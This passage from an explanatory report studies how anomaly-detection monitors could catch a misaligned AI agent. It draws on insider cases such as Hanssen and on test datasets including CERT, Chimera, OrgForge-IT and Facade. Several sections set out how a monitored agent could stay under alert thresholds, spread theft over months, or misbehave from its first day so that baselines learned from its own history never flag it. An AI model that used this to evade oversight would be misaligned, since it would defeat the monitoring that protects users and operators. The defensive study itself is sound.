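An alternative is to leave the reference where it was. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page devised in the 1950s for industrial quality control, compares each day with a fixed reference and keeps a running total of the excess:

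new total = old total + today's value − reference − allowance

If the result is negative, the total resets to zero. The allowance keeps ordinary variation from building up in the total. Common choices are an allowance of half a standard deviation and an alarm when the total exceeds five standard deviations. For the customer-service agent, the reference is 120, the allowance is 5, and the alarm sounds when the total exceeds 50.

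Suppose again that the agent's reads rise by 1.5 a day. For the first three days, the excess is smaller than the allowance and the total stays at zero. The total reaches 1 on day 4, 13 on day 7 and 50 on day 11, and the alarm sounds on day 12. The agent is then reading 138 files a day, which would not look unusual on any single day. The table gives the day of the first alarm for three rates of drift, again ignoring noise. The middle column shows a simpler method, a fixed limit of 150 reads a day, which is three standard deviations above the original mean.

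| Extra reads per day | Updating average | Fixed limit of 150 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | never | day 21 | day 12 |
| 0.5 | never | day 61 | day 24 |
| 0.1 | never | day 301 | day 82 |

Keeping the reference fixed is enough to catch all three drifts eventually. Adding up the deviations catches them sooner, and the advantage is greatest when the drift is slow. Neither method helps catch constant misconduct, because the reference already includes it.

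The fixed reference also makes CUSUM prone to false alarms when the work changes. Under stable conditions, these settings produce a false alarm about once every 900 days. But suppose the company gains customers and the agent now needs to read 140 files a day. The total grows by 15 a day, triggers the alarm on day 4, and keeps climbing until someone changes the reference. The updating average would typically absorb 20 extra reads a day without an alarm, whether the agent needed the files for its work or was stealing them, because 20 reads is less than three standard deviations.

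Kerviel's desk grew for legitimate reasons. Its average trading volume doubled in 2007, and the number of exchange-traded funds it handled rose from 12 to 80 in two years. A CUSUM chart with a 2005 baseline would probably have flagged honest traders too. An AI agent's work can change just as much, and an update to its underlying model can alter its behavior overnight.

One remedy is to measure activity relative to workload, for example files read per customer query. This ratio stays the same if reads rise in proportion to queries, and increases if reads rise faster. The method requires a query count that the agent cannot influence.

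Otherwise, a reviewer has to decide after each alarm whether to raise the reference. If the reviewer raises it whenever an explanation sounds plausible, the reference follows the drift upward in steps, much as an updating average does. The explanation therefore has to come from someone other than the agent, such as the manager who assigned the new work, whereas control staff at Société Générale usually asked Kerviel himself to explain.

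## Robert Hanssen, an insider who knew the monitoring

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow at intervals from 1979 to 2001, spent most of his career in counterintelligence, which looks for spies. Unlike Montes, who could only guess how her employer watched its staff, he knew how the FBI conducted its searches, and in his last years at the bureau he could read about them on his office computer. Pistillo and colleagues name him among the human insiders whose access they compare with that of AI models. The main public account is *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General.

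### Three periods of spying

Hanssen joined the FBI in January 1976. In March 1979 he moved to counterintelligence in New York, where he helped set up a database of foreign officials. That November he offered his services to the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. He stopped in the spring of 1981, after his wife caught him reading a GRU message in their basement.

In October 1985, just after leaving a headquarters unit that handled the FBI's most sensitive Soviet sources, Hanssen volunteered to the KGB. He broke off contact again in December 1991. He said he stopped out of guilt, but the inspectors were skeptical, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and he knew the FBI and CIA had begun a new hunt for a mole. He tried to approach a GRU officer in 1993 and failed. In 1999, deep in debt, he resumed spying and continued until his arrest.

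Hanssen gave Moscow more than 6,000 pages and 26 computer disks, and was paid over $600,000 in cash and diamonds for them, according to the FBI agent Stefan Pluta's *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants* (2001). He also betrayed dozens of human sources, and the Soviets executed at least three of them.

A baseline based on an employee's own history would have suited Hanssen better than Montes. As far as anyone knows, he worked at the FBI for almost four years before he began spying. The FBI started using its computerized case system in October 1995, during his longest break from spying, so a profile built in 1996 would have described a man who was not passing secrets.

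### Searches that nobody reviewed

From 1995 Hanssen was the FBI's liaison at a State Department office. The job took a few hours a day, and nobody supervised him. His computer gave him access to the FBI's case system, Automated Case Support (ACS), which logged what each user retrieved.

The FBI audited his log after he became a suspect. Pluta's affidavit gives examples of searches on 35 dates between July 1997 and January 2001. Hanssen searched for his own name, his home address, the park where he exchanged packages with the Russians, and the term "dead drop" (a hiding place for such exchanges). Twelve of the dates fall before he resumed contact with Moscow. In the spring of 1999 he also came across the FBI's hunt for a KGB mole. The mole was Hanssen, but the investigators suspected a CIA officer.

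For years nobody looked at these records. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI did not review audit trails unless someone had alleged wrongdoing. *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002), by the Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs, concluded that an auditing program "would surely have flagged" Hanssen's efforts to learn whether he was under investigation.

Whether a behavioral baseline would have flagged Hanssen's searches depends on the features it recorded. The Commission found that he used only his ordinary access rights, so a rule against unauthorized access would have caught little. His daily number of searches might have looked normal too. But he repeatedly looked up his own home address, which few honest employees can have had reason to do, so a peer baseline that recorded such searches would probably have singled him out. A baseline learned from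 his own activity during 1998 would have included them as part of his routine. The inspectors recommended an audit program, closer to a fixed standard than to a baseline, to detect employees who use FBI systems to find out whether they are under investigation.

The FBI also received other warnings that it did not pursue. In 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor about $5,000 in unexplained cash, and the supervisor dismissed it. Later, FBI technicians found a password-breaking program on Hanssen's computer. He said he had needed it to connect a color printer. As at Société Générale, the suspect's explanation was accepted, and Hanssen faced no consequences.

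The log also makes monitoring look more effective than it would have been. Hanssen searched so freely because he did not expect an audit, and he told debriefers that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. If he had known that the FBI was reviewing its logs, he would presumably have searched differently or not at all.

### The source that identified him

The FBI investigated the CIA officer at length and later exonerated him. In its search for this mole, it did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any FBI employee until late 2000. A former KGB officer then helped it obtain material from the Russian side. According to Pluta, the evidence included a plastic bag with two of Hanssen's fingerprints and a recording of a 1986 telephone call, on which two colleagues recognized his voice. The FBI gave him a new job at headquarters, where it could watch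 him, and arrested him on February 18, 2001, after he left a package at a drop site. He received a life sentence.

Montes's case also depended on information from the other side. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's follow-up, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007), described recruiting people inside hostile intelligence services as the most valuable tool for identifying moles. An AI agent that pursues its own goals has no foreign handler whose files could expose it. Investigators can examine the model itself, but otherwise they rely more on records of its conduct.

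### What a known baseline still limits

If the FBI had run a baseline and Hanssen had known its settings, he could have stayed within them, but only by giving up any activity that would have exceeded them. The same is true of the customer-service agent from the earlier examples, which reads an average of 120 files a day and triggers an alert above 160. Without a monitor, it might copy 10,000 customer records in an afternoon. To avoid an alert, it could make only about 40 extra reads on a typical day, so the same theft would take about 250 days.

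The monitor may never raise an alert in that time, but it still slows the damage. The delay gives other safeguards, such as a routine audit or a customer's complaint, time to work. A lower alert threshold slows the agent further but causes more false alarms.

To stay hidden for months, the agent must stay well below 40 extra reads a day, because reviewers can also look at long-run totals. An average that rises from 120 to almost 160 is obvious within days, even if no single day crosses the threshold.

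### How small departures add up as evidence

Suppose 1% of an agent's file reads normally involve a sensitive record, such as a customer's bank details. The agent then starts reading these records slightly more often than it needs to, which raises the share to 1.1%. After 100 reads, the expected number of sensitive records is 1.1 instead of 1, a difference nobody could notice. After 100,000 reads, it is 1,100 instead of 1,000. An honest agent's count has a standard deviation of only about 31, so the excess is now hard to explain by chance.

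The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much evidence an average observation provides for telling two distributions apart. For a baseline P and an alternative Q, it is:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

The sum runs over every kind of act x, and ln is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive when they differ. In the example there are two kinds of act, sensitive reads and all others, so:

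D = 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.011) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.989) ≈ 0.0000474

A theorem called Stein's lemma, which *Applications of Information Theory* (2016) sets out with a proof, turns this figure into a sample size. Suppose the monitor holds its false positive rate at some fixed level and uses the best possible test. Its miss rate, meaning the share of misbehaving agents that it fails to flag, then shrinks roughly as e^(−nD), where n is the number of observations. Solving for n gives:

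n ≈ ln(1 / miss rate) / D

For a miss rate of 1%, ln(100) is about 4.6, and dividing that by 0.0000474 gives roughly 97,000 reads. The table compares this with the numbers for larger departures from the same 1% baseline.

| Share of sensitive reads | Reads needed | Days at 120 reads a day | Extra sensitive reads by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 97,000 | 810 | 97 |
| 1.2% | 26,000 | 215 | 52 |
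| 2% | 1,500 | 12 | 15 |

If the agent halves its departure from the baseline, detection takes about four times as long, because for small departures the divergence shrinks with the square of the departure. The agent does half as much harm per day but about twice as much before the monitor catches it. The baseline therefore limits the rate of harm more firmly than the total. Over a deployment of a given length, it also limits the total, because the number of extra acts an agent can hide grows only with the square root of its activity. An agent that does four times as much work can hide about twice as much harm.

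Even 97,000 reads is an optimistic estimate. Stein's lemma applies as the number of observations becomes very large, when the exact false positive rate matters little. At 97,000 reads it still matters a great deal, since a test that misses only 1% of misbehaving agents would also flag about 24% of honest ones. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) addresses the more practical problem of meeting targets for both error rates. If both have to be 1%, a calculation using bell curves gives about 225,000 reads, or five years of work for this agent.

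Operators of AI agents have an advantage the FBI lacked, because they can pool the logs of many copies of the same model. A hundred copies, each reading 120 files a day, reach 225,000 reads in 19 days. If all of them have the same bad habit, the operator can find it in the pooled logs within that time, provided the baseline comes from a source other than the copies.

### Assumptions behind the calculation

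*Asymptotically Optimal Tests for One- and Two-Sample Problems* (2026) specifies that Stein's lemma applies when both distributions are known, but a real monitor has to estimate the baseline. If it estimates a 1% share from the 3,600 reads in a 30-day learning window, the standard error is about 0.17 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.1-point change the monitor is meant to detect.

The baseline also has to stay valid while the evidence builds up. Over two years, a new product or a change in the mix of customers could easily move the share of sensitive reads by more than 0.1 points. A monitor with enough data to detect the agent's deviation would also detect these changes, and a reviewer would have to tell the two apart.

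If 1.1% of the files the agent reads have been sensitive since its first day, the baseline built from its own history is also 1.1%. The divergence is then zero, so no number of observations is enough to detect constant misconduct like Montes's.

The calculation assumes that reads are independent. If sensitive reads always came in runs of ten, because one complaint required ten such files, each run would provide about as much evidence as a single read did before. The monitor would then need roughly ten times as many reads. *The Generalized Chernoff-Stein Lemma, Applications and Examples* (2025) extends the theorem to correlated observations, but applying the extension requires a model of how the reads are related.

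The formula also assumes a steady departure from the baseline, but Hanssen stopped spying for four years and later for more than seven. A running total that is never reset would keep the evidence from an active period, although years of ordinary work would dilute it. A dynamic profile would gradually lose that evidence.

Most of all, the monitor has to measure the right feature. Suppose honest employees never search for their own home address, and a spy does so in one search out of 1,000. The divergence is then about 0.001, and 4,600 searches are enough for a 1% miss rate. There would be no false alarms, because only a spy would make such a search. Real behavior doesn't separate honest employees from spies this cleanly, but a well-chosen feature can save more time than a better test. The monitor's designers have to think of that feature in advance, but the FBI's inspectors recommended watching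 for self-searches only after Hanssen had made them.

### Harm that leaves an ordinary record

The calculation limits the number of unusual acts. This limits harm only if each act can do limited damage and the damage requires acts that the monitor measures. In October 1985 Hanssen wrote to the KGB that three Soviet officers were secretly working for the United States. The Soviets executed two of them and sentenced the third to hard labor. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames also betrayed them at around the same time, so Hanssen was not solely responsible, but his part required only naming the three officers in a letter.

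Hanssen learned much of the most important material he gave the KGB through his job in the headquarters unit. The Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs found that he usually collected material during his routine work as a manager, as it crossed his desk or came up in conversation. When a spy passes on only what his job requires him to read, his reading has the same distribution as an honest colleague's, so a monitor can't distinguish the two by what they read, however long it runs.

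Accumulating evidence therefore works best against harm that takes many acts, such as copying a customer database a few records at a time. When a single disclosure of a secret does the damage, the evidence arrives too late, and restricting who can read the secret protects it better. The FBI determined that about 500 of the documents Hanssen opened in ACS should have been more restricted. Tighter restrictions on those files would have limited the damage even if nobody had suspected him.

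## The CERT dataset and other tests with simulated insiders

The cases of Montes, Kerviel and Hanssen show how three insiders escaped notice, but three cases are too few to estimate how often a detector would catch people like them. To measure a detection rate, researchers need many known insiders and a full log of what they and their colleagues did. Employers rarely share such logs, so most tests use simulated ones.

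### How Carnegie Mellon made the dataset

The most widely used simulation is the CERT dataset, named after a division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The institute and the company ExactData built it for Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS), a program of the US military research agency DARPA. *Bridging the Gap* (Glasser and Lindauer, 2013) describes how they built it.

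Their software simulates an organization and generates about 500 days of logs from its computers. Each employee has friends, a manager, interests, personality scores and a level of job satisfaction, and these affect one another. For instance, layoffs make the remaining colleagues less satisfied, and dissatisfied employees become less punctual. The logs record logons, web visits, emails, removable drive connections and files copied to those drives.

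To add insiders, the team wrote attack scenarios with the help of counterintelligence experts. The software turned each scenario into log entries in the same format as everyone else's and mixed them into the ordinary activity. Researchers receive an answer key, so they can count what a detector caught and missed. Because the team wrote each scenario by hand, the dataset has few distinct ones.

Glasser and Lindauer had no comparable real data, so they set most of the simulation's parameters by judgment. They warn that researchers can use the dataset to confirm that a detector finds, say, the top 0.1% of USB drive users, but not that these users are more likely to be malicious. *Facade* (2024), a paper by Google engineers, adds that the simulated employees' honest activity is so predictable that tests on the dataset may understate false positive rates.

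### Scenarios that begin with a change of habit

The *Release 4, Dataset 2 Notes*, which document version 4.2 of the dataset, say that each user's average habits persist from day to day. For example, each user normally copies a certain number of files, and a departure from that number can be a significant sign. The notes also list the signals that detectors may look for and sum them up as "radical changes in behavior".

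The table pairs the five scenarios in version 6.2 with the changes that would reveal them. Glasser and Lindauer describe the changes in the layoff scenario. The other pairings are inferences from the list in the version 4.2 notes.

| Scenario | Change in habits |
|---|---|
| An employee logs in outside working hours with a removable drive, leaks data to WikiLeaks and then leaves | Logons at unusual times for that user, and drive use by someone who rarely used drives |
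| A user browses job sites, approaches competitors and steals data on a thumb drive | New browsing habits and a sharp rise in drive use |
| A system administrator steals a supervisor's password and sends an alarming mass email | A jump in the number of emails sent |
| A user logs in to another person's machine, searches for files and emails them home over three months | Logons to a machine the user does not normally use, and new email recipients |
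| An employee whose group has suffered layoffs uploads documents to Dropbox | Less punctual hours, then uploads |

The three-month theft is the closest to Montes's spying because it is repetitive and lasts a long time. But it takes up less than a fifth of the simulated period, so a detector would still have plenty of ordinary activity to compare it with.

### How the number of insiders inflates scores

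Version 4.2 has 1,000 users, of whom 70 are insiders. Version 6.2 has 4,000 users and only 5 insiders. According to the notes for version 4.2, its share of malicious activity is unrealistically high.

This matters because researchers often summarize a detector's performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

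The score ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if both quantities are high. Suppose a detector flags 90% of insiders and 2% of honest users. In version 4.2 it would flag 63 insiders and about 19 honest users, for a precision of 77% and an F1 of 0.83. In version 6.2 it would flag four or five insiders and about 80 honest users. Its precision would be about 5% and its F1 only 0.10, although the detector is the same. (Bayes' rule gives the general relation between precision and the base rate.)

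Jurišić and Tomičić (2026), in *The Cert Dataset Decade*, reviewed 131 studies that trained detectors on CERT data. Nearly half used version 4.2 and less than a quarter used version 6.2. Jurišić and Tomičić call the result a "performance bubble". They also found that the studies split the data in different ways, which makes their scores hard to compare. Few of the studies reported how long detection took or how many alerts an analyst would have to read to find an insider.

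Some detectors score well on the harder version, 6.2. Flynt (2026), in *OrgForge-IT*, cites an F1 of 0.894 for a language model that Song, Zhang and Gao had trained further on descriptions of user behavior. But version 6.2 has only five insiders, so missing one lowers the share caught by 20 percentage points.

In *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (September 2026), Kausar, Muallem and colleagues tested two detectors on 252 users from version 4.2 of the CERT dataset. The first used simple rules and thresholds, and raised an average of 79.72 false alerts a day. The second raised an alert only when it had at least two different kinds of evidence, such as unusual file activity and a suspicious email. This cut false alerts to 6.32 a day, but the share of insiders caught at least once fell from 100% to 81%.

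The first detector caught every insider, but its precision implies that it flagged about 215 of the 252 users at some point. The published rates also imply that the sample included all 70 of the version's insiders. If so, more than a quarter of the users were malicious, and flagging everyone would have produced an F1 of 0.43, compared with 0.49 for the first detector and 0.68 for the second. CERT is a simulated dataset, but Kausar and colleagues describe it as a real enterprise dataset and treat the result as evidence that their method works outside simulations.

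The results are worse when counted by user-day, meaning one user's activity on one day. Of the sample's 76,622 user-days, 966 (1.26%) were malicious. The second detector's published scores work out to about 190 correct alerts and 3,200 false ones over the whole period, a precision of about 6%.

### Why ROC-AUC can mislead

F1 depends on where the designers set the alert threshold. Two other measures cover every possible threshold. The first is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC-AUC). The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an area of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

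The second measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC). This curve plots precision against the detection rate, also called recall. Random guessing gives a score roughly equal to the base rate, so a PR-AUC of 0.5 would be poor if half the cases were harmful but excellent if one in 1,000 were.

ROC-AUC can hide a large number of false alerts. If a company records 100,000 harmless user-days in a month, a false positive rate of 1% means 1,000 false alerts. That rate is barely visible on the ROC curve, but the precision-recall curve shows very low precision because there may be only a few dozen correct alerts among the false ones. The second detector that Kausar and colleagues tested had a respectable ROC-AUC of 0.776 but a PR-AUC of only 0.046, compared with about 0.013 for guessing.

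*Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (Beadles and Cain, 2026) uses PR-AUC as its main measure for this reason. Its figures are probably still somewhat too high, because Beadles and Cain chose the weights in their anomaly score by trying many combinations and keeping the one with the highest PR-AUC on the test data.

### Simulated insiders in a real company

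The ADAMS program also tested detectors on real logs. Senator, Goldberg and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, used records of about 5,500 employees at a company they could not name. Monitoring software on the employees' computers recorded about 5.5 million actions a day.

A separate team led by CERT wrote misconduct scenarios based on real cases and added the corresponding log entries to the records of selected employees. It altered the records of 13 people on 98 user-days in September 2012 and 6 people on 44 user-days in October. In the main scenario, three colleagues conspired to steal intellectual property and start a new company. The researchers who built the detectors received the answers only after they had submitted their results.

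The researchers ran 484 experiments. The table compares three detectors on the September data. The first two used the same algorithm, which learns to distinguish real user-days from artificial ones made by combining feature values at random. One version ranked each day's activity against the same employee's other days that month, and the other ranked it against all employees on the same day. The third detector looked for a pattern its designers had written down in advance, in which a leader recruits others to steal files.

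| Detector | ROC-AUC | Harmful user-days in top 50 | In top 500 | In top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with own history | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
| Comparison with all employees | 0.863 | 2 | 20 | 57 |
| Written pattern | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 |

Senator and colleagues concluded that comparing employees with their own other days worked best, and this method has the highest ROC-AUC of the three. But a security team that could review 500 user-days a month, or about 17 a day, would have found 3 of the 98 harmful ones with this method, 20 by comparing employees with one another, and 43 with the written pattern. Comparing employees with their own days finds more than the other two methods only if reviewers can examine thousands of user-days. In October it reached the study's headline ROC-AUC of 0.979, but its top 50 user-days included just 2 of the 44 harmful ones.

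The written pattern had an advantage because the main scenario closely resembled the crime its designers had imagined. It found nothing in the 33 of 98 harmful user-days that did not fit its assumptions. The program later ran longer tests with scenarios that the developers had not anticipated. *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, by Young, Memory and colleagues, covers eight months of real activity, and *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* covers sixteen. Both report that a combination of detectors found a wide variety of the simulated insiders inserted into that activity.

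Real logs avoid the problem of simulated honest behavior, but they don't come with a complete record of who was malicious. The ADAMS researchers treated all the original activity as legitimate because malicious insiders are rare. If one of the 5,500 employees really was stealing, the scoring counted any alert about that person as a false alarm.

### Newer simulations that use language models

Language models can now simulate staff who write sensible emails and respond to each other. In *Chimera*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) simulated three organizations (a game developer, a finance company and a medical institution), each with 20 employees played by AI agents. Over a simulated month, the agents held meetings, planned their days and worked on tasks, and some also carried out one of 15 types of attack. Five security experts rated the realism of the resulting logs at 4.20 out of 5, compared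 with 1.78 for CERT.

Detectors also did worse on Chimera's logs than on CERT's. Yu and colleagues report average F1 scores of 0.83 on Chimera and 0.99 on CERT in their summary. Their detailed results are lower, at 0.69 to 0.82 on Chimera and 0.91 to 0.96 on CERT, with averages of about 0.76 and 0.93. The gap between the datasets is about the same in both sets of figures.

When Yu and colleagues trained three of the four detectors on CERT and tested them on Chimera, the detectors flagged every case as an attack. Their precision of 30% was therefore just the share of test cases that were attacks. That share would be far smaller in any real company, so even the lower F1 scores would drop there.

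In Chimera, agents that ran on a DeepSeek model typically worked until 10:47 p.m., about three hours later than those on an OpenAI model, because they got stuck revising documents. If a company used several models, a harmless agent could look abnormal against a peer baseline merely because it ran on a different model from most of the others.

Flynt's OrgForge-IT, from March 2026, tests language models as the detectors. Conventional software decides every event in a simulated company, and a language model only writes the text of messages, so the records cannot contradict each other. The test covers 51 simulated days and 2,904 records, of which 106 relate to real threats. It has three threat subjects:

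- Jordan, who is careless, puts a password or similar secret in shared code from day 5.
- Tasha, who is disgruntled, reads other departments' task tickets and logs in at odd hours from day 10.
- Jax, who is malicious, steals data in several ways from day 18.

Ten models first chose which employees to investigate and then gave a verdict on each. The main scores leave out Jordan because the first step required at least two warning signs. All ten models caught Tasha and Jax, but eight also accused Chris, an innocent employee whose account Jax had broken into after a phone call. With two correct accusations and one false one, each of those eight had a precision of 67%, a detection rate of 100% and an F1 of 0.80.

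DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B had the same F1 score but very different workloads. Flynt measured how many innocent employees each model flagged in the period before any misconduct. DeepSeek flagged 1 of 48 (a false positive rate of 0.021), and Llama flagged 39 of 48 (0.813). Llama still reached the same F1 because the score covers only the final verdicts, and by then the model had investigated almost everyone.

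The other two models, Devstral 2 123B and Claude Opus 4.6, cleared Chris by comparing the intruder's activity with a baseline of Chris's own past behavior. They noticed that the intruder's device and login method differed from the ones Chris normally used, and that Chris was working as usual the same day. The comparison worked because Chris had behaved honestly in the past.

### The honest period in existing tests

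In OrgForge-IT, each threat subject behaves normally until the assigned day, and no model flagged any of them before then. Flynt concludes that the models detect changes in behavior rather than recognize the subjects from their earlier conduct.

Other tests have a similar design. Beadles and Cain, who used version 5.2 of the CERT dataset, divided each insider's record into a normal period before the attack, the attack, and a normal period after it, with a week's gap on either side of the attack. They trained their detector on the insiders' own normal periods. In the ADAMS test, the employees whose records were altered had an average of about seven harmful days in a month, and the rest of each record was real work. Kausar and colleagues also ran their own simulation, in which the insiders misbehave only after a 60-step warm-up that the detector uses to learn what is normal.

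This design is reasonable for human staff, most of whom turn against their employer after they are hired. It is a weaker guide to practice because employers do not know when their staff were honest. *Unsupervised User-Based Insider Threat Detection Using Bayesian Gaussian Mixture Models* (Bertrand, Desharnais and Tawbi, 2022) points out that an organization can hardly guarantee that its historical logs are free of threats.

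The published scores of own-history detectors are therefore very weak evidence of how well they would catch an AI agent that is misaligned from the start. If the agent's misconduct is constant, as Montes's was, even a detector with an F1 of 0.99 on the CERT dataset might do no better than chance.

Scores for other kinds of detector apply better to an agent that is misaligned from the start. The ADAMS detector that compared each employee with all the others did not need that person to have an honest past. It ranked 20 harmful user-days in its top 500, which is some of the most relevant evidence in these studies, although the result comes from a single month with 13 altered records. Like any peer baseline, it also needs most peers to be honest, which may not be true of agents that all run on one model. The written pattern scored each user-day against employees who fit the same profile, so it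 also needed mostly honest peers, and its designers had to guess the crime.

Many CERT and Chimera studies use another kind of detector, which learns from labeled examples of attacks. It could in principle recognize an attack that began on the first day, but its training examples mostly come from insiders whose behavior changed, so it may have learned to recognize the change.

### A test with misconduct from the first day

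A direct test would use pairs of simulated agents that commit the same harmful acts at the same rate. One would start committing them on the first day, and the other after an honest learning period of, say, 30 days. The difference between their detection rates would measure how much a detector relies on the honest period. The theory predicts that a detector based only on an agent's own history would flag the first agent about as often as an honest one.

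The test would also need honest agents with equally heavy workloads, to check that the detector responds to misconduct rather than just volume. According to the CERT documentation, every simulated user has a normal number of file copies, so someone who had stolen files every day since the start would look like an honest user with a high number. Researchers could then raise the share of misaligned agents from one in a hundred to all of them, to find the point at which a peer baseline stops working. To make the results useful to a security team, they would report how many misaligned agents each detector catches within a fixed number of alerts.

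No published study appears to have run this test. Chimera comes closest, because its attackers are AI agents that receive their harmful goal when the software creates them, before the first simulated day. However, they attack because of an instruction, not because training went wrong. They also keep doing ordinary work while the software searches their schedules for the best moment to attack, much like a misaligned agent that waits for an opportunity. Eight of the 15 attack types recur, so some attackers may begin early in the month, but the main results compare organizations and models, not starting dates.

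The existing tools would need only modest changes. Chimera's software could schedule harmful acts for every day of the month. In OrgForge-IT the starting day is a setting, so researchers could change it to day 1. They would then need another way to measure false alarms, because Flynt's evaluation measures them on records from before the misconduct begins, and no such records would exist.

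## Facade, the insider detector used at Google

Google has used Facade since 2018 to look for malicious insiders among its staff. Facade compares employees with their coworkers, so it does not depend on each employee having an honest past. Using real logs, Google's engineers copied simulated attacks into the data from which Facade learns what is normal, then checked whether it could still find the attackers.

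In a 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference, *FACADE High-Precision Insider Threat Detection Using Contrastive Learning*, Kantchelian, Bursztein and Neo described a system that scans billions of events a day, and they released an open-source version. The engineers presented the full paper, *Facade*, at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026. They write that within weeks of its launch the system uncovered several serious malicious events that nobody had suspected, but they describe these only in general terms.

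### Why Google tested on its own logs

Google's engineers considered the public datasets unsuitable, mainly because the honest activity in the CERT simulation was too predictable. Other researchers have improved the simulated attacks but not the honest activity. Facade also needs data on who has used each file and who works with whom, and the engineers found no public dataset with both.

Their other complaint is that published detectors often have false positive rates of around 1%, far too high for a company of Google's size.

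The engineers also chose to have Facade score every access separately instead of counting events, which is the usual method. A count can expose someone who downloads thousands of documents, but only after the downloads, and it will miss someone who opens a single chip design.

### Two networks and a distance

Facade covers three kinds of access: opening documents, querying database tables, and sending requests to internal websites and services. For each one, it estimates how well the person fits the resource, meaning the thing accessed.

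One neural network represents the employee, mostly through a weighted list of coworkers. Coworkers get more weight if they often attend meetings with the employee, especially small ones, or often exchange code reviews with the employee. Having the same manager or cost center (a budget unit) also counts. The network also receives the employee's job type and length of service, but not the employee's name.

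A second network represents the resource by who has used it. If Alice made 60% of the past accesses to a document and Carol made 40%, the network receives "Alice 0.6, Carol 0.4". This input doesn't include the document's contents or show whether someone viewed the document or shared it. Google trains a separate version of this network for each kind of access.

Each network turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The anomaly score is the cosine distance between the two arrows, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. Facade's embeddings contain no negative numbers, so the score runs from 0, when the arrows point the same way, to 1, when they are at right angles. A chip engineer should score close to 0 on a design that teammates use, and much higher on a payroll file.

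Facade can score new staff and new documents without retraining because its inputs are lists of people. It updates the information on each employee daily. In tests, a model trained on year-old data found the highest-ranked attacks about as well as a newer one.

Facade does not score the first access to any resource, because the resource has no history yet. It also excludes anything that more than 2,000 people use in a day.

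### Training on mismatched pairs

Google had very few known attacks to learn from and expected the next one to look different, so its engineers made artificial anomalies from ordinary logs. Each real access pairs a resource with the person who used it. The software shuffles these pairs so that a resource one person opened appears next to someone else. Training adjusts the networks until real pairs get low scores and mismatched pairs get high ones.

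Suppose a company has two employees, Alice, who designs chips, and Bob, who runs the payroll. Each makes 500 accesses.

| | Chip design | Payroll file | Old chip manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 488 | 10 | 2 |
| Bob | 10 | 490 | 0 |

The networks learn to rank these combinations by a quantity called lift:

lift = P(a,c) / (P(a) × P(c))

Here a is the action (access to a particular resource) and c is the context (the person's role and coworkers). P(a,c) is the share of all events that have both a and c, while P(a) and P(c) are the shares that have a and that have c. The chip design accounts for 498 of the 1,000 accesses, and Bob makes half of the 1,000. If people opened files at random, about 249 accesses would be Bob opening the chip design. Only 10 are, so the lift is 10 / 249, or about 0.04. For Alice and the chip design, it is 488 / 249, or about 1.96.

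The old manual shows why lift is more useful than rarity. Only two of the 1,000 accesses were to it, but Alice made both, so their lift is 2 and they look normal. An access is suspicious only if it is rarer for someone in that role than it is overall.

Shuffling leads to lift because it draws the two halves of a pair independently. The probability of combining a and c is therefore P(a) × P(c) in a mismatched pair and P(a,c) in a natural one. Bob and the chip design appear together in 10 of 1,000 natural pairs and in about 249 of 1,000 mismatched pairs. A network should therefore classify this combination as mismatched and give it a high score.

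The engineers prove this for a simplified case. Let w be the score of a pair, and let ℓ be a penalty function that falls as its input rises. A natural pair costs ℓ(−w), which penalizes high scores, and a mismatched pair costs ℓ(w), which penalizes low ones. If both kinds have equal weight, the average cost of the combination is:

P(a,c) × ℓ(−w) + P(a) × P(c) × ℓ(w)

At the lowest cost, the derivative with respect to w is zero, which gives:

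ℓ′(w) / ℓ′(−w) = P(a,c) / (P(a) × P(c))

The right side is the lift. For the penalty functions the proof allows, the left side falls as w rises, so a combination with higher lift gets a lower score. With the common logistic penalty, ℓ(t) = ln(1 + e^(−t)), the best score is exactly −ln(lift), which is about 3.2 for Bob and the chip design and −0.7 for Alice. Facade uses a different penalty and scale, but only the order of the scores matters for choosing which events to review.

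The result has a precedent in language processing. *InfiniteWalk* (2020) recounts Levy and Goldberg's proof that a similar method for representing words learns the logarithm of the same ratio, apart from a constant.

The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate score for every combination. It also leaves out the software's check that the two halves of a mismatched pair come from different people. Facade's networks have to generalize from similar people and resources, so they can only approximate the ranking by lift.

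Shuffling sometimes produces a normal pair, for instance when it swaps two teammates with the same job, but this seems to do little harm. Detection appeared to improve slightly when the engineers deliberately labeled some natural pairs as mismatched, up to 5% of the mismatched set.

A more serious danger is that the networks learn a shortcut. If both halves of a pair identified the employee, for example through a login cookie in a web request, the networks could recognize natural pairs by checking whether the identities matched. They would do perfectly in training and then give the lowest score to every real access, including theft. The engineers try to remove such traces, and they tune the system on people and resources left out of the training data.

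### What changes for someone dishonest from the first day

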